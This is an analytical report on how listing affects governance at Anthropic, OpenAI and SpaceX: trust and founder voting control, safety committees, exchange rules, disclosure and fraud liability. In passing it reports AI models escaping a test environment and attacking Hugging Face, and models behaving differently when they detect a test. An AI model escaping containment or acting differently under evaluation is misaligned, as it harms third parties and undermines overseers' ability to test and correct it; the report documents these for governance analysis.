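The charter was public before the offering, but in early October outsiders could not read the trust agreement or a separate Voting Agreement to which the trust is a party. loops pointed out that the Voting Agreement might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, and thought that Anthropic might publish both documents as part of the offering. The prospectus now describes the rights of each class, the deadlock rule and the conditions under which Class F ends. A prospectus summary is a poor substitute for the agreements, though, because their exact wording would decide a dispute between the founders and the trust.

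### Most of the founders have left

Class F disappears after the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. When only three remain, any two of them can use the share to direct 50.1% of the vote. If Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, were two of the three, one family would control the general vote.

Ninety days after the fifth departure, the Class A holders would have all the general votes. They could elect three directors, and the hedge fund with 40% of Class A would have a good chance of filling all three seats. The trust would still elect four directors, and the public could remove the trust's powers by amendment only if the board proposed it and the trust agreed. Anthropic would probably also lose its controlled-company exemption.

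Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from this point. The prospectus gives the trust no management role, so it would do this by choosing the directors who choose the chief executive. Its position would be stronger because no single holder would have a majority of the general vote. It would also be weaker, because the founders could no longer protect the trust's directors from angry investors, as they can now when they agree with those directors. New shareholders with three seats on the board could make every delay a public fight. It is also unclear what happens to the power to override the trust, which needs the founders' votes, once Class F is gone. If the power lapses, the trust becomes almost impossible to remove. If it passes to Class A, public shareholders gain a say over the trust, which they lack today.

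### What the listing fixed and what it left to management

The listing locked in who chooses Anthropic's directors. The trust's four seats have no expiry date, and on any likely reading of the terms, outside investors can no longer vote to remove them. If Anthropic gave the seats up, it could not easily recreate them under Nasdaq's rules. The founders' 50.1% is equally secure as long as three of them stay. Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties. Anthropic's public benefit status depends mainly on the trust's directors, who can refuse to propose dropping it.

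Anthropic's management still makes most of the decisions that affect safety directly, including the company's scaling policy, which ties safety tests to what its models can do, and the published constitution it trains them on. Last spring, the company also decided to release a model called Mythos only selectively. In the prospectus, the founders recall "forgoing substantial revenue" until they had built satisfactory safeguards for their most capable model. That episode is the best evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but it happened before the company had a share price, and the share classes would not require a later management to do the same.

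Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads it as willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but to take other steps to slow frontier AI only if the whole industry does. Its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails, so a director who wanted to slow that work would be opposing the company's strategy. Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, several times what it raised in November. Anthropic will probably need to raise more money from investors before it has paid for all that computing.

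Gadinis is more favourable. He credits Anthropic with writing its own rules before regulators did and explaining its decisions clearly, and argues that its governance "can protect that promise, but cannot fulfill it alone". He sees monitoring as its main weakness, because people inside a failing company usually know about the failure long before anyone outside does. Anthropic itself warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. This seriously limits the trust, because its directors can delay a model only if somebody has noticed the problem and told them about it.

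In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast recorded after the filing, Frazier and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discuss what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. One answer is to move more of Anthropic's decisions from policy into the charter, which the company could still do after listing. For example, a clause could require a board vote before the release of any model above a certain risk level. This would take no votes away from public shareholders, so Nasdaq's voting policy should not prevent it. The board would have to propose the clause and a majority of the general vote would have to approve it, and the founders could supply that majority themselves.

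## OpenAI's foundation and SpaceX's founder control

At Anthropic, a trust and the founders each choose part of the board. A charity can choose every director at OpenAI, as Elon Musk can at SpaceX. American exchanges would treat the two much the same way, although only the charity has a duty to put safety ahead of profit.

### What the Foundation holds

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed to separate the two and leave the non-profit to run charitable projects. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed it to change that plan. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the for-profit business, a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

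The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which nobody else holds. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms that OpenAI agreed with the state. While the Foundation holds these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated mission, sell the business or, with some exceptions, issue shares that vote on directors.

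The Foundation separately owns ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at the closing these made up 26% of the company and were worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and other investors and staff held the rest. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell all of its ordinary shares and still control the board.

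Selling shares would weaken that control, though. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that opposed the original plan, explains that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share has one vote, the holders of the other 74% need about nine-tenths of their own votes to reach two-thirds of the total (66.7 / 74 ≈ 0.90). If the Foundation sold all its shares, they would need only two-thirds. The Foundation would still appoint the replacements, so shareholders could never install a board of their own. But directors may be less willing to delay a product if they expect to lose their seats for it.

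### A separate rule for safety decisions

On safety and security, OpenAI's charter suspends the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. They must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". If a six-month safety delay would cost $5 billion in sales, Anthropic's directors could consider that loss, but OpenAI's could not. The rule is narrow, and Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and mission could conflict, such as lobbying.

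The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can itself demand safeguards, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution listing the committee's powers was public when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the arrangement in September. OpenAI had also not explained what counts as a safety and security decision. The coalition wanted to know, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

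When regulators approved the structure, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has since provided some evidence. He testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

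In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server, the company patched it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By September, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had heard about any of this in time. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The power to halt a release would also have been of limited use, because the models did their damage before OpenAI released them.

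### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven board members also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. Both men attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the structure's first year, notes that the memorandum required a second Foundation-only director within a year and that Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before the deadline.

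If Kolter and Christiano wanted to replace the company's directors for ignoring a safety warning, they would need six of the Foundation's eleven votes, assuming a simple majority. Four of those votes would have to come from others, who would be voting on their own seats or those of close colleagues.

OpenAI says the overlap between the boards avoids "fragmented governance", and the argument has some merit. Directors who sit on both boards see the company's papers, so management would find it hard to hide things from the Foundation. But these directors also know how much money caution would cost the company. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals but says of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

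Some directors also have business interests that depend on OpenAI. According to the *Report Card*, Sam Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Two directors appointed to both boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

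Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has a large stake in OpenAI. The stake was worth close to $200 billion by September, so a 10% fall in the company's value would cost the charity about $20 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public might need caution.

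### November 2023 as a test of board power

In 2023 the non-profit's board had more formal power than the Foundation has now, because it controlled the business outright. Four of its six directors voted to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for around a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Another of the four described a "toxic culture of lying", according to Atkins (2026), *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*.

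The vote was valid, but the dismissal was reversed within a week. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Sutskever signed it too. The dismissal had also put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board could dismiss the chief executive but could not make employees stay under a new one, and without them it would have had no working company to hold to its mission.

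Trial testimony in 2026 blamed bad legal advice for the OpenAI ouster, though experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause (Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*). Better preparation might have helped, since the directors gave staff very little explanation, but staff could still have left.

According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the crisis started OpenAI's effort to restructure. The new rules make a repeat harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, found that dismissing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, instead of a simple majority of the non-profit's board. If Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, dismissing him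 takes six votes out of eight, so any three of the eight can protect him. The Foundation could replace the directors first, but that is slower and gives staff and investors more time to organise.

If the company went public, employees could usually sell their shares on any trading day, so a board dispute could no longer take away their chance to sell, though it could still lower the share price.

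### A filing and a postponement

OpenAI confirmed on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an offering. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were advising on a listing that could come as early as the autumn. A confidential filing lets SEC staff review a draft prospectus in private, and the company must publish it at least fifteen days before it starts marketing the shares. Until the prospectus is published, outsiders can't see how it describes Class N or the safety committee.

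State officials were already scrutinising OpenAI. A group of attorneys general told the SEC in a letter of 12 May that Altman had "a history of self-dealing", according to Beecher Local's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* (2026). Days after the filing, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported a much larger investigation into user safety, data practices and child protection.

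In July, Aguilar and Bracy described a letter to the SEC from EyesOnOpenAI, their coalition of more than 50 non-profit, labour and philanthropic organisations. The letter asked for full disclosure of OpenAI's governance risks, and Aguilar and Bracy argued that the SEC should pause the offering or attach conditions to it until it gets that disclosure. They think investors may not realise that a charity controls the company and is legally required to put its mission above the share price. The request fits the SEC's role fairly well, because SEC staff can withhold approval until the prospectus explains the structure.

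Their claim about money is weaker. They say that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation got fair value for what it gave up, and that a court or regulator could order OpenAI to transfer more equity to the Foundation. But the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that the state hired its own financial adviser, Moelis, to analyse the deal. Moelis's analysis isn't a published appraisal, so outsiders still can't check the price, though a court seems unlikely to reopen it.

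On 11 September Altman told Fortune that there would be no offering in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". He wanted to work on safety and alignment, and on how industry and governments could cooperate, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. This explanation is plausible because it came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but it is the third one for the delay. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that people had been talking about a 2027 listing for months, first because the company wasn't ready and then because Altman was reportedly holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. The delay is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI will give up money for safety.

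### What New York and London would ask of OpenAI

OpenAI could probably list in New York with its present structure. London's main category would be harder.

| Question | NYSE or Nasdaq | London's main category |
|---|---|---|
| May Class N continue? | Yes, because it predates the offering | Unclear; if it counts as a weighted voting share, it faces a ten-year limit |
| Is the Foundation a controlling holder? | Yes, so OpenAI could be a controlled company | Probably not, with 26% of the ordinary votes |
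| Must the board be mostly independent? | Not under the exchange's rules | At least half, or an explanation |
| Must public shareholders elect directors? | No | Yearly re-election, or an explanation |
| May an outside committee approve safety decisions? | No rule against it | May conflict with the rule on board discretion |

OpenAI fits the controlled-company definition better than Anthropic does, because one corporation chooses its whole board. But OpenAI could make little use of the exemption, since its memorandum with California requires a majority of independent directors and fully independent audit, pay and nominating committees. The board itself decides who is independent, though, and an exempt company need not apply the exchange's detailed independence tests outside the audit committee. Directors whose businesses sell to OpenAI or buy from it would deserve the most scrutiny.

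The Foundation must approve new shares that vote on directors, so Altman and other insiders could not give themselves a block of votes like the Anthropic founders' without its agreement. The wording might also cover the shares sold in the offering, if they had a vote on directors.

A US listing could make the safety committee's contract public, since companies normally have to file their important contracts with the prospectus. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights and Class N would both survive an offering. The filed documents would largely show whether they would.

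In London, the ten-year limit would be a bigger problem for the Foundation than for a trust with individual trustees, because the Foundation is a corporation and could not argue that individuals hold the shares. The committee's approval right could also conflict with the rule on board discretion. OpenAI could argue that the Foundation is part of its group rather than an outsider, because British company law treats a body that can appoint most of a company's directors as its parent, but the FCA might not accept that.

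### Could the state agreements give way?

California's memorandum has no end date, and neither side can end it alone. Any dispute goes to the San Francisco Superior Court. But the memorandum mainly entitles the state to notice. The Foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a charter amendment that weakens Class N, or a headquarters outside California. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. If the state objected, it would still have to convince a court that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duties. The memorandum does not require notice of a stock exchange listing, though Delaware expects advance notice of significant governance changes.

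Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board also decides whether to give up Class N. Public shareholders could not force it to do so, but if investors came to believe that the safety committee was costing them a great deal, the company might offer the Foundation tens of billions of dollars in extra shares to surrender control. The Foundation's directors could argue that the money would do more for humanity than the veto. Something similar has happened before. Until October 2025, OpenAI capped its investors' profits and reserved artificial general intelligence for the non-profit to govern. It dropped both commitments in the restructuring that gave the Foundation its 26% stake.

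The attorneys general would be the main obstacle to such a deal, and they have already made OpenAI rewrite one plan. Aguilar and Bracy say that California has confirmed an ongoing investigation of the company. But both attorneys general are elected, and a successor might care less. According to the memorandum, OpenAI brings California thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year, which any attorney general would have to consider before a long fight. The agreements seem to protect much better against outside shareholders than against a Foundation board that is inclined to agree to a deal.

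### SpaceX gives the same power to its founder

SpaceX raised $75 billion in June by selling 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, and the underwriters' option brought the total to about $86 billion. The company is a Texas corporation with one-vote Class A shares for the public and ten-vote Class B shares, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk has about 82.3% of the votes and is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman.

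Class B holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves. Anthropic uses the same legal device for its trust, but at SpaceX the founder holds this right. The right matters most if SpaceX keeps issuing stock. For Musk to fall to half the general vote, the company would have to add about 65 new one-vote shares for every 100 existing votes. Even then, he would lose control of only the minority of seats that all shareholders elect together. He would keep control of the majority as long as he held most of the Class B votes.

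The special votes have no sunset clause. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wants such votes to end seven to fifteen years after an offering, according to the National Law Review. Only Musk, his family and certain entities may receive Class B shares, which convert to Class A if they pass to anyone else (Particle News). According to Fortune (2026), a group of pension fund overseers wrote that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself.

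SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and shareholders have fewer ways to sue as a result. A shareholder must own 3% of the company to sue its directors on its behalf, which is about $54 billion of stock at its listing valuation of roughly $1.8 trillion. At a listed Delaware public benefit corporation, $2 million of stock is enough to sue over the balancing duty. SpaceX's bylaws also send shareholders' other claims to binding arbitration and rule out class actions. If SpaceX misled investors about the safety of Grok, its AI model, each investor would have to bring a separate case, with no jury and no ordinary appeal. The SEC only recently began to allow companies to adopt such bylaws.

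No trust or foundation chooses any of SpaceX's directors. Musk's votes decide who fills the Class B seats and, for now, the other seats too. The board could set up an AI safety committee that might do useful work, but its members would owe their seats to Musk, the person they were supposed to restrain. Little in the prospectus suggests that restraint is a priority. It presents Grok as a "truth-seeking" model and promises to train new versions "at high velocity". It also says that the company "embraces failure as an essential learning opportunity", an approach that is sensible for developing uncrewed rockets but riskier for releasing AI models to the public.

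Musk could still choose caution. He has warned about AI for years, and no investor could stop him from shelving a dangerous model. He could probably even give a safety body some of the Class B seats without breaching Nasdaq's voting policy, since public shareholders never had a vote on those seats. But Nasdaq requires none of this, and it gives a controlled company the same exemptions whether the controller is a charity or a founder with no duty to anyone but shareholders.

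London's rules would have let Musk keep his ten-vote shares but given other shareholders somewhat more say. Without accepting those rules, SpaceX offered British retail investors shares that trade only on Nasdaq and Nasdaq Texas (SpaceX, *Launch of UK Retail Offer*, 2026).

### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

xAI did once have a formal commitment of this kind. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that the company had given up the status by May 2024. That was only a couple of months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. He later asked a federal court for as much as $134 billion in damages and for OpenAI's conversion to be undone (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*), and he lost, as Grinstein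 (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*, noted.

xAI was private when it made the change, so no stock exchange or public shareholder had anything to do with it, and more than a year passed before the press noticed. OpenAI could not have done the same so quietly. It would have needed the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation would have had to notify California first. By the time SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and took it public four months later, there was no public benefit commitment left for the listing to erode.

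## How share prices, disclosure and lawsuits affect a listed board

Public shareholders cannot vote out any director at Anthropic or SpaceX while the founders stay in control. Directors can still be taken to court or lose money when the share price falls, and their company can lose researchers to a competitor or run short of money. Most of the financial pressure favours releasing models sooner, while the legal pressure mainly makes it expensive to mislead investors about the risks.

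### Pay, staff and quarterly results

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares and options. An Anthropic employee with 10,000 shares had $830,000 of stock at the offer price. If the board delayed a model and the price fell by 20%, that employee would see a $166,000 loss the same day. Employees have little say over who sits on the board, but they can leave for a competitor that offers them new shares.

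The founders have more at stake. A 10% fall in the share price costs each of them about $2 billion on paper, or about $400 million excluding the shares they have pledged to give away.

The date on which executives can sell their shares can also affect investment. In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found that research and capital spending grew more slowly when more of a chief executive's shares were about to vest. Companies had set the vesting dates years earlier, so the dates probably did not reflect current prospects. This could also happen at a founder-controlled company, because it does not depend on shareholder votes. A board can reduce the temptation to hold back investment by making executives keep their shares for years after they vest.

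Anthropic must now publish results every quarter. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, a pace that would more than quadruple revenue in a year. But Mowshowitz described this as "not good growth", partly because Anthropic's models had lost ground to competitors', and prediction markets marked the company down by about 4%. With expectations this high, if a safety delay cost a tenth of a quarter's revenue, investors would see a shortfall of about $1.7 billion but not the accident that the delay had prevented.

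Customers can give a company a commercial reason to be careful. Gadinis contrasts Anthropic, whose biggest clients are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, with xAI, which relies heavily on advertising and so earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot. Businesses pay for a model they can trust, so a serious accident could cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. The share price should reflect that risk, but delaying a release is certain to hurt the next set of results, while an accident may never happen.

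### Raising more capital

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. Even with the money from the November share sales, it is about $550 billion short of its computing commitments, and customers, lenders or new shareholders will have to supply the difference over the coming years. Its future leases for computing and infrastructure come to $417 billion, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026).

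The lower a company's share price, the more shares it must sell to raise the same amount of money. Raising $100 billion at $83 a share takes about 1.2 billion new shares, or nearly 7% of the roughly 18 billion shares implied by Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. At half the price it takes 2.4 billion, or about 13%. The founders would keep their 50.1% of the votes either way, but at the lower price they and their staff would own less of the company. Investors who cannot outvote the founders can still put pressure on the board by refusing to buy new shares.

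Computing contracts make a delay more expensive because a company usually owes the rent whether or not it releases the model it planned to run. A private company with the same leases would face the same pressure.

### Index funds and proxy advisers

Index funds buy whatever is in an index, such as the S&P 500, so joining one brings steady demand for a company's shares. The firms that run the indices can therefore put pressure on companies with unequal votes by leaving them out. S&P Dow Jones Indices barred companies with several share classes from the S&P 500 in July 2017, a few months after Snap sold non-voting shares. Lyft, Pinterest and Airbnb listed with unequal votes while the ban was in force, and S&P dropped it in April 2023.

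FTSE Russell, another index firm, adopted a milder rule in 2017 that requires public shareholders to hold more than 5% of a company's votes. Anthropic could have been close to that threshold on its first day. Its offering was about 6% of all its shares, and Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, so the new buyers would have had about 3% of the vote if every share were Class A. The true figure is higher because the business partners' Class N shares do not vote, and it will rise as early investors sell.

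Index rules affect a company most before it lists, when it can still change its share classes. SpaceX was the first big test of new inclusion rules, and Axios thought this might help Anthropic and OpenAI by showing investors how the rules worked. Once a company is in an index, the funds that track the index cannot sell its shares over a safety decision they dislike, which weakens the market's power to punish such decisions.

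Proxy advisers, such as Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, recommend how investors should vote. ISS generally opposes directors of companies whose shares carry unequal votes, unless the extra votes end within seven years of listing. At Anthropic, even if every other Class A holder followed that advice, the founders would still elect their directors. At Meta, most of the outside shareholders who vote have repeatedly backed proposals to end Mark Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares, and he has defeated them every time. A large protest vote can embarrass a board, but activists at Etsy and Danone had more power because shareholders there could replace directors.

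### What research on going public has found

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) comes closest to an experiment. It compares 1,488 US companies that went public between 1985 and 2003 with 323 that filed to do so but withdrew. Companies that withdraw may be weaker to begin with, so Bernstein used Nasdaq index movements in the two months after each filing, because a falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw but should have little to do with how good its research will be several years later.

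Companies that went public produced about as many patents as those that stayed private, but their new patents received about 40% fewer citations. Their inventors were about 18% more likely to leave, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' patents.

Part of Bernstein's result applies poorly to Anthropic. The decline in patent citations was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that managers with more secure jobs felt less pressure. Anthropic's founders are more secure than almost any of those managers. The staff departures are a bigger worry, because employees who become rich at a listing can leave no matter how the company divides its votes. If safety researchers leave, the trust's directors will find out less about dangerous models. But patent citations measure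 influence on later inventions, so a company's citations could fall without it becoming less careful.

For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives, mostly at listed companies, and interviewed about 20 more. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and more than half said they would delay a new project even if the company lost some value as a result. To make earnings smoother, 78% said they would give up value, though most of them would give up only a little.

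Safety testing is an easy target for such cuts because it costs money now and its benefits are hard to see. The executives' motives also apply to leaders whom shareholders cannot vote out. More than four in five said meeting targets helped build credibility with the capital market, and many cared about their own reputations. Anthropic's founders cannot lose their jobs to a shareholder vote, but they need that credibility to raise money. The survey recorded what executives thought they would do, and it covered few companies growing as fast as an AI developer.

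In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist matched listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested about 7% of their assets a year and the listed ones about 4%. Private companies also responded about four times as strongly to new investment opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which suggests that the stock market is the cause.

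Later evidence has complicated this picture. In a 2021 study of US corporate tax returns, Naomi Feldman and colleagues found that listed companies invested more than private ones, mainly because they spent more on research. Neither study compared listed companies with and without founder control. Critics of an AI developer, however, fear that it will build too much too quickly. If listing made Anthropic more reluctant to build data centres, it might slow the race to develop more powerful models.

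### Risk factors and fraud suits

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must describe the main risks to investors under the heading "risk factors". About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's October filing covered risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company warned that its most capable models could help people develop chemical and biological weapons. It also wrote that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had bypassed them before.

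These warnings inform investors and also protect the company. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence, and directors can avoid liability only by showing that they made a reasonable investigation. Damages are roughly how far the shares have fallen below the offer price, minus any part of the fall that had other causes. If Anthropic's shares fell $23 below the offer price, to $60, and buyers blamed a false statement for the whole fall, the most they could recover on 1.127 billion shares would be about $26 billion.

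In practice, they would probably recover much less. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that buyers must show that their shares came from the registered offering. Anthropic's insiders began selling shares from outside that offering within days of the listing, so people who bought later on the open market will struggle to show that theirs came from it.

Statements a company makes after it lists fall under the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5. To sue successfully, shareholders must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money when the truth came out. They often sue soon after an accident because the fall in the share price gives them a measurable loss. The SEC can also act over safety statements. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that, after two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, it had misled investors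 about the plane. Its former chief executive paid $1 million.

A risk warning can be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Google's parent, Alphabet, had found a flaw that exposed users' data on its social network, but told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the shareholders' lawsuit to proceed, and the company later settled for $350 million. Since then, lawyers have had good reason to make sure that warnings disclose when a risk has materialised.

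Investors can sue over a false statement only if it cost them money. A listed AI company might promise to pause if its safeguards fall short and then quietly ignore the promise. If the news makes investors expect faster growth, the share price rises and nobody has a loss to sue over. Saying nothing is also fairly safe, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a pure omission does not breach Rule 10b-5. Disclosing only part of a worrying test result can be riskier than not mentioning it.

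### The duty to monitor

Directors also have a duty to oversee the company, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, or if they knowingly ignore that system's warnings. Carelessness alone is not a breach, but a breach counts as bad faith, so directors can owe damages for it.

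Courts rarely let these claims against directors proceed, but the main exceptions involve safety. Three people died in a 2015 listeria outbreak traced to ice cream made by Blue Bell, an American company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors because they had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety, the central risk of the business. In 2021, the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim over Boeing's crashes. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise.

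Directors' duty of oversight would be much harder to apply where an AI model was unsafe but the company broke no law. Delaware judges have mostly applied the duty where a company broke the law, and in 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor its mortgage risks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes a claim more plausible because it requires large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. Anthropic addresses that law in a compliance document separate from its scaling policy, so breaking the policy would not automatically break the law.

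Anthropic's scaling policy gives its directors the kind of reporting system the duty of oversight requires. The board receives the company's reports on model risk and a quarterly update on staff complaints that the company is not following the policy. These documents make it hard to argue that the directors had no system. They also create a record of what the directors knew, so a board that approved a model after reading about such a complaint would have to explain why.

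Blue Bell was privately owned, so a board's duty of oversight does not depend on a listing. Listing creates many more potential plaintiffs and attracts law firms that look for such cases. Delaware sets a minimum stake for shareholders who sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, but not for those who sue over oversight.

### The threshold in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. There are two ways to meet it. One is for models to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress it would have had without much help from AI, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and even faster progress seems likely to follow.

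Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective computation used to train models grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years in one would increase it by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic changed its account of this threshold twice in the fifteen days after its public filing. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares the three versions. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), also covers the second version.

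| Date of filing | Would Anthropic notice a speed-up in its research? | Had it met the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice until afterwards | No warning that it was close |
| 2 November | It had missed one in the past and might do so again | It might do so "imminently", but no current model had crossed it |
| 10 November | Same as 2 November | Yes, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

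The SEC declared the registration statement effective eight days after the last change, and Section 11 liability depends on whether the statement was accurate on that date. If Anthropic had known that it met the threshold and still told investors that it might soon do so, it would have taken the kind of risk that cost Alphabet $350 million. Federal law also protects companies' forecasts in fraud suits, but not forecasts made in initial public offerings. The legal reasons to disclose were strong, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

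In the new wording, Anthropic also did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and thought that the public version understated the speed-up. From the private figures, METR calculated a factor of 1.97, just short of double, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models because they could help competitors, so investors cannot check the basis for the November decision.

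Mowshowitz noticed similar caution elsewhere in the filing, where Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. It wrote, for example, that "concerns have been raised" about catastrophic risks, without directly giving its own view.

Research suggests that legal exposure improves companies' risk factor disclosures. *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), by Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard, found that companies at greater risk of being sued disclosed more risk factors, updated them more often and made them easier to read. The gap narrowed after the SEC made risk factors compulsory in 2005, because other companies improved theirs. Anthropic's two amendments fit this pattern, although comments from SEC staff may have prompted them. Liability seems to have led the company to publish the conclusion, but did little to make it publish its evidence.

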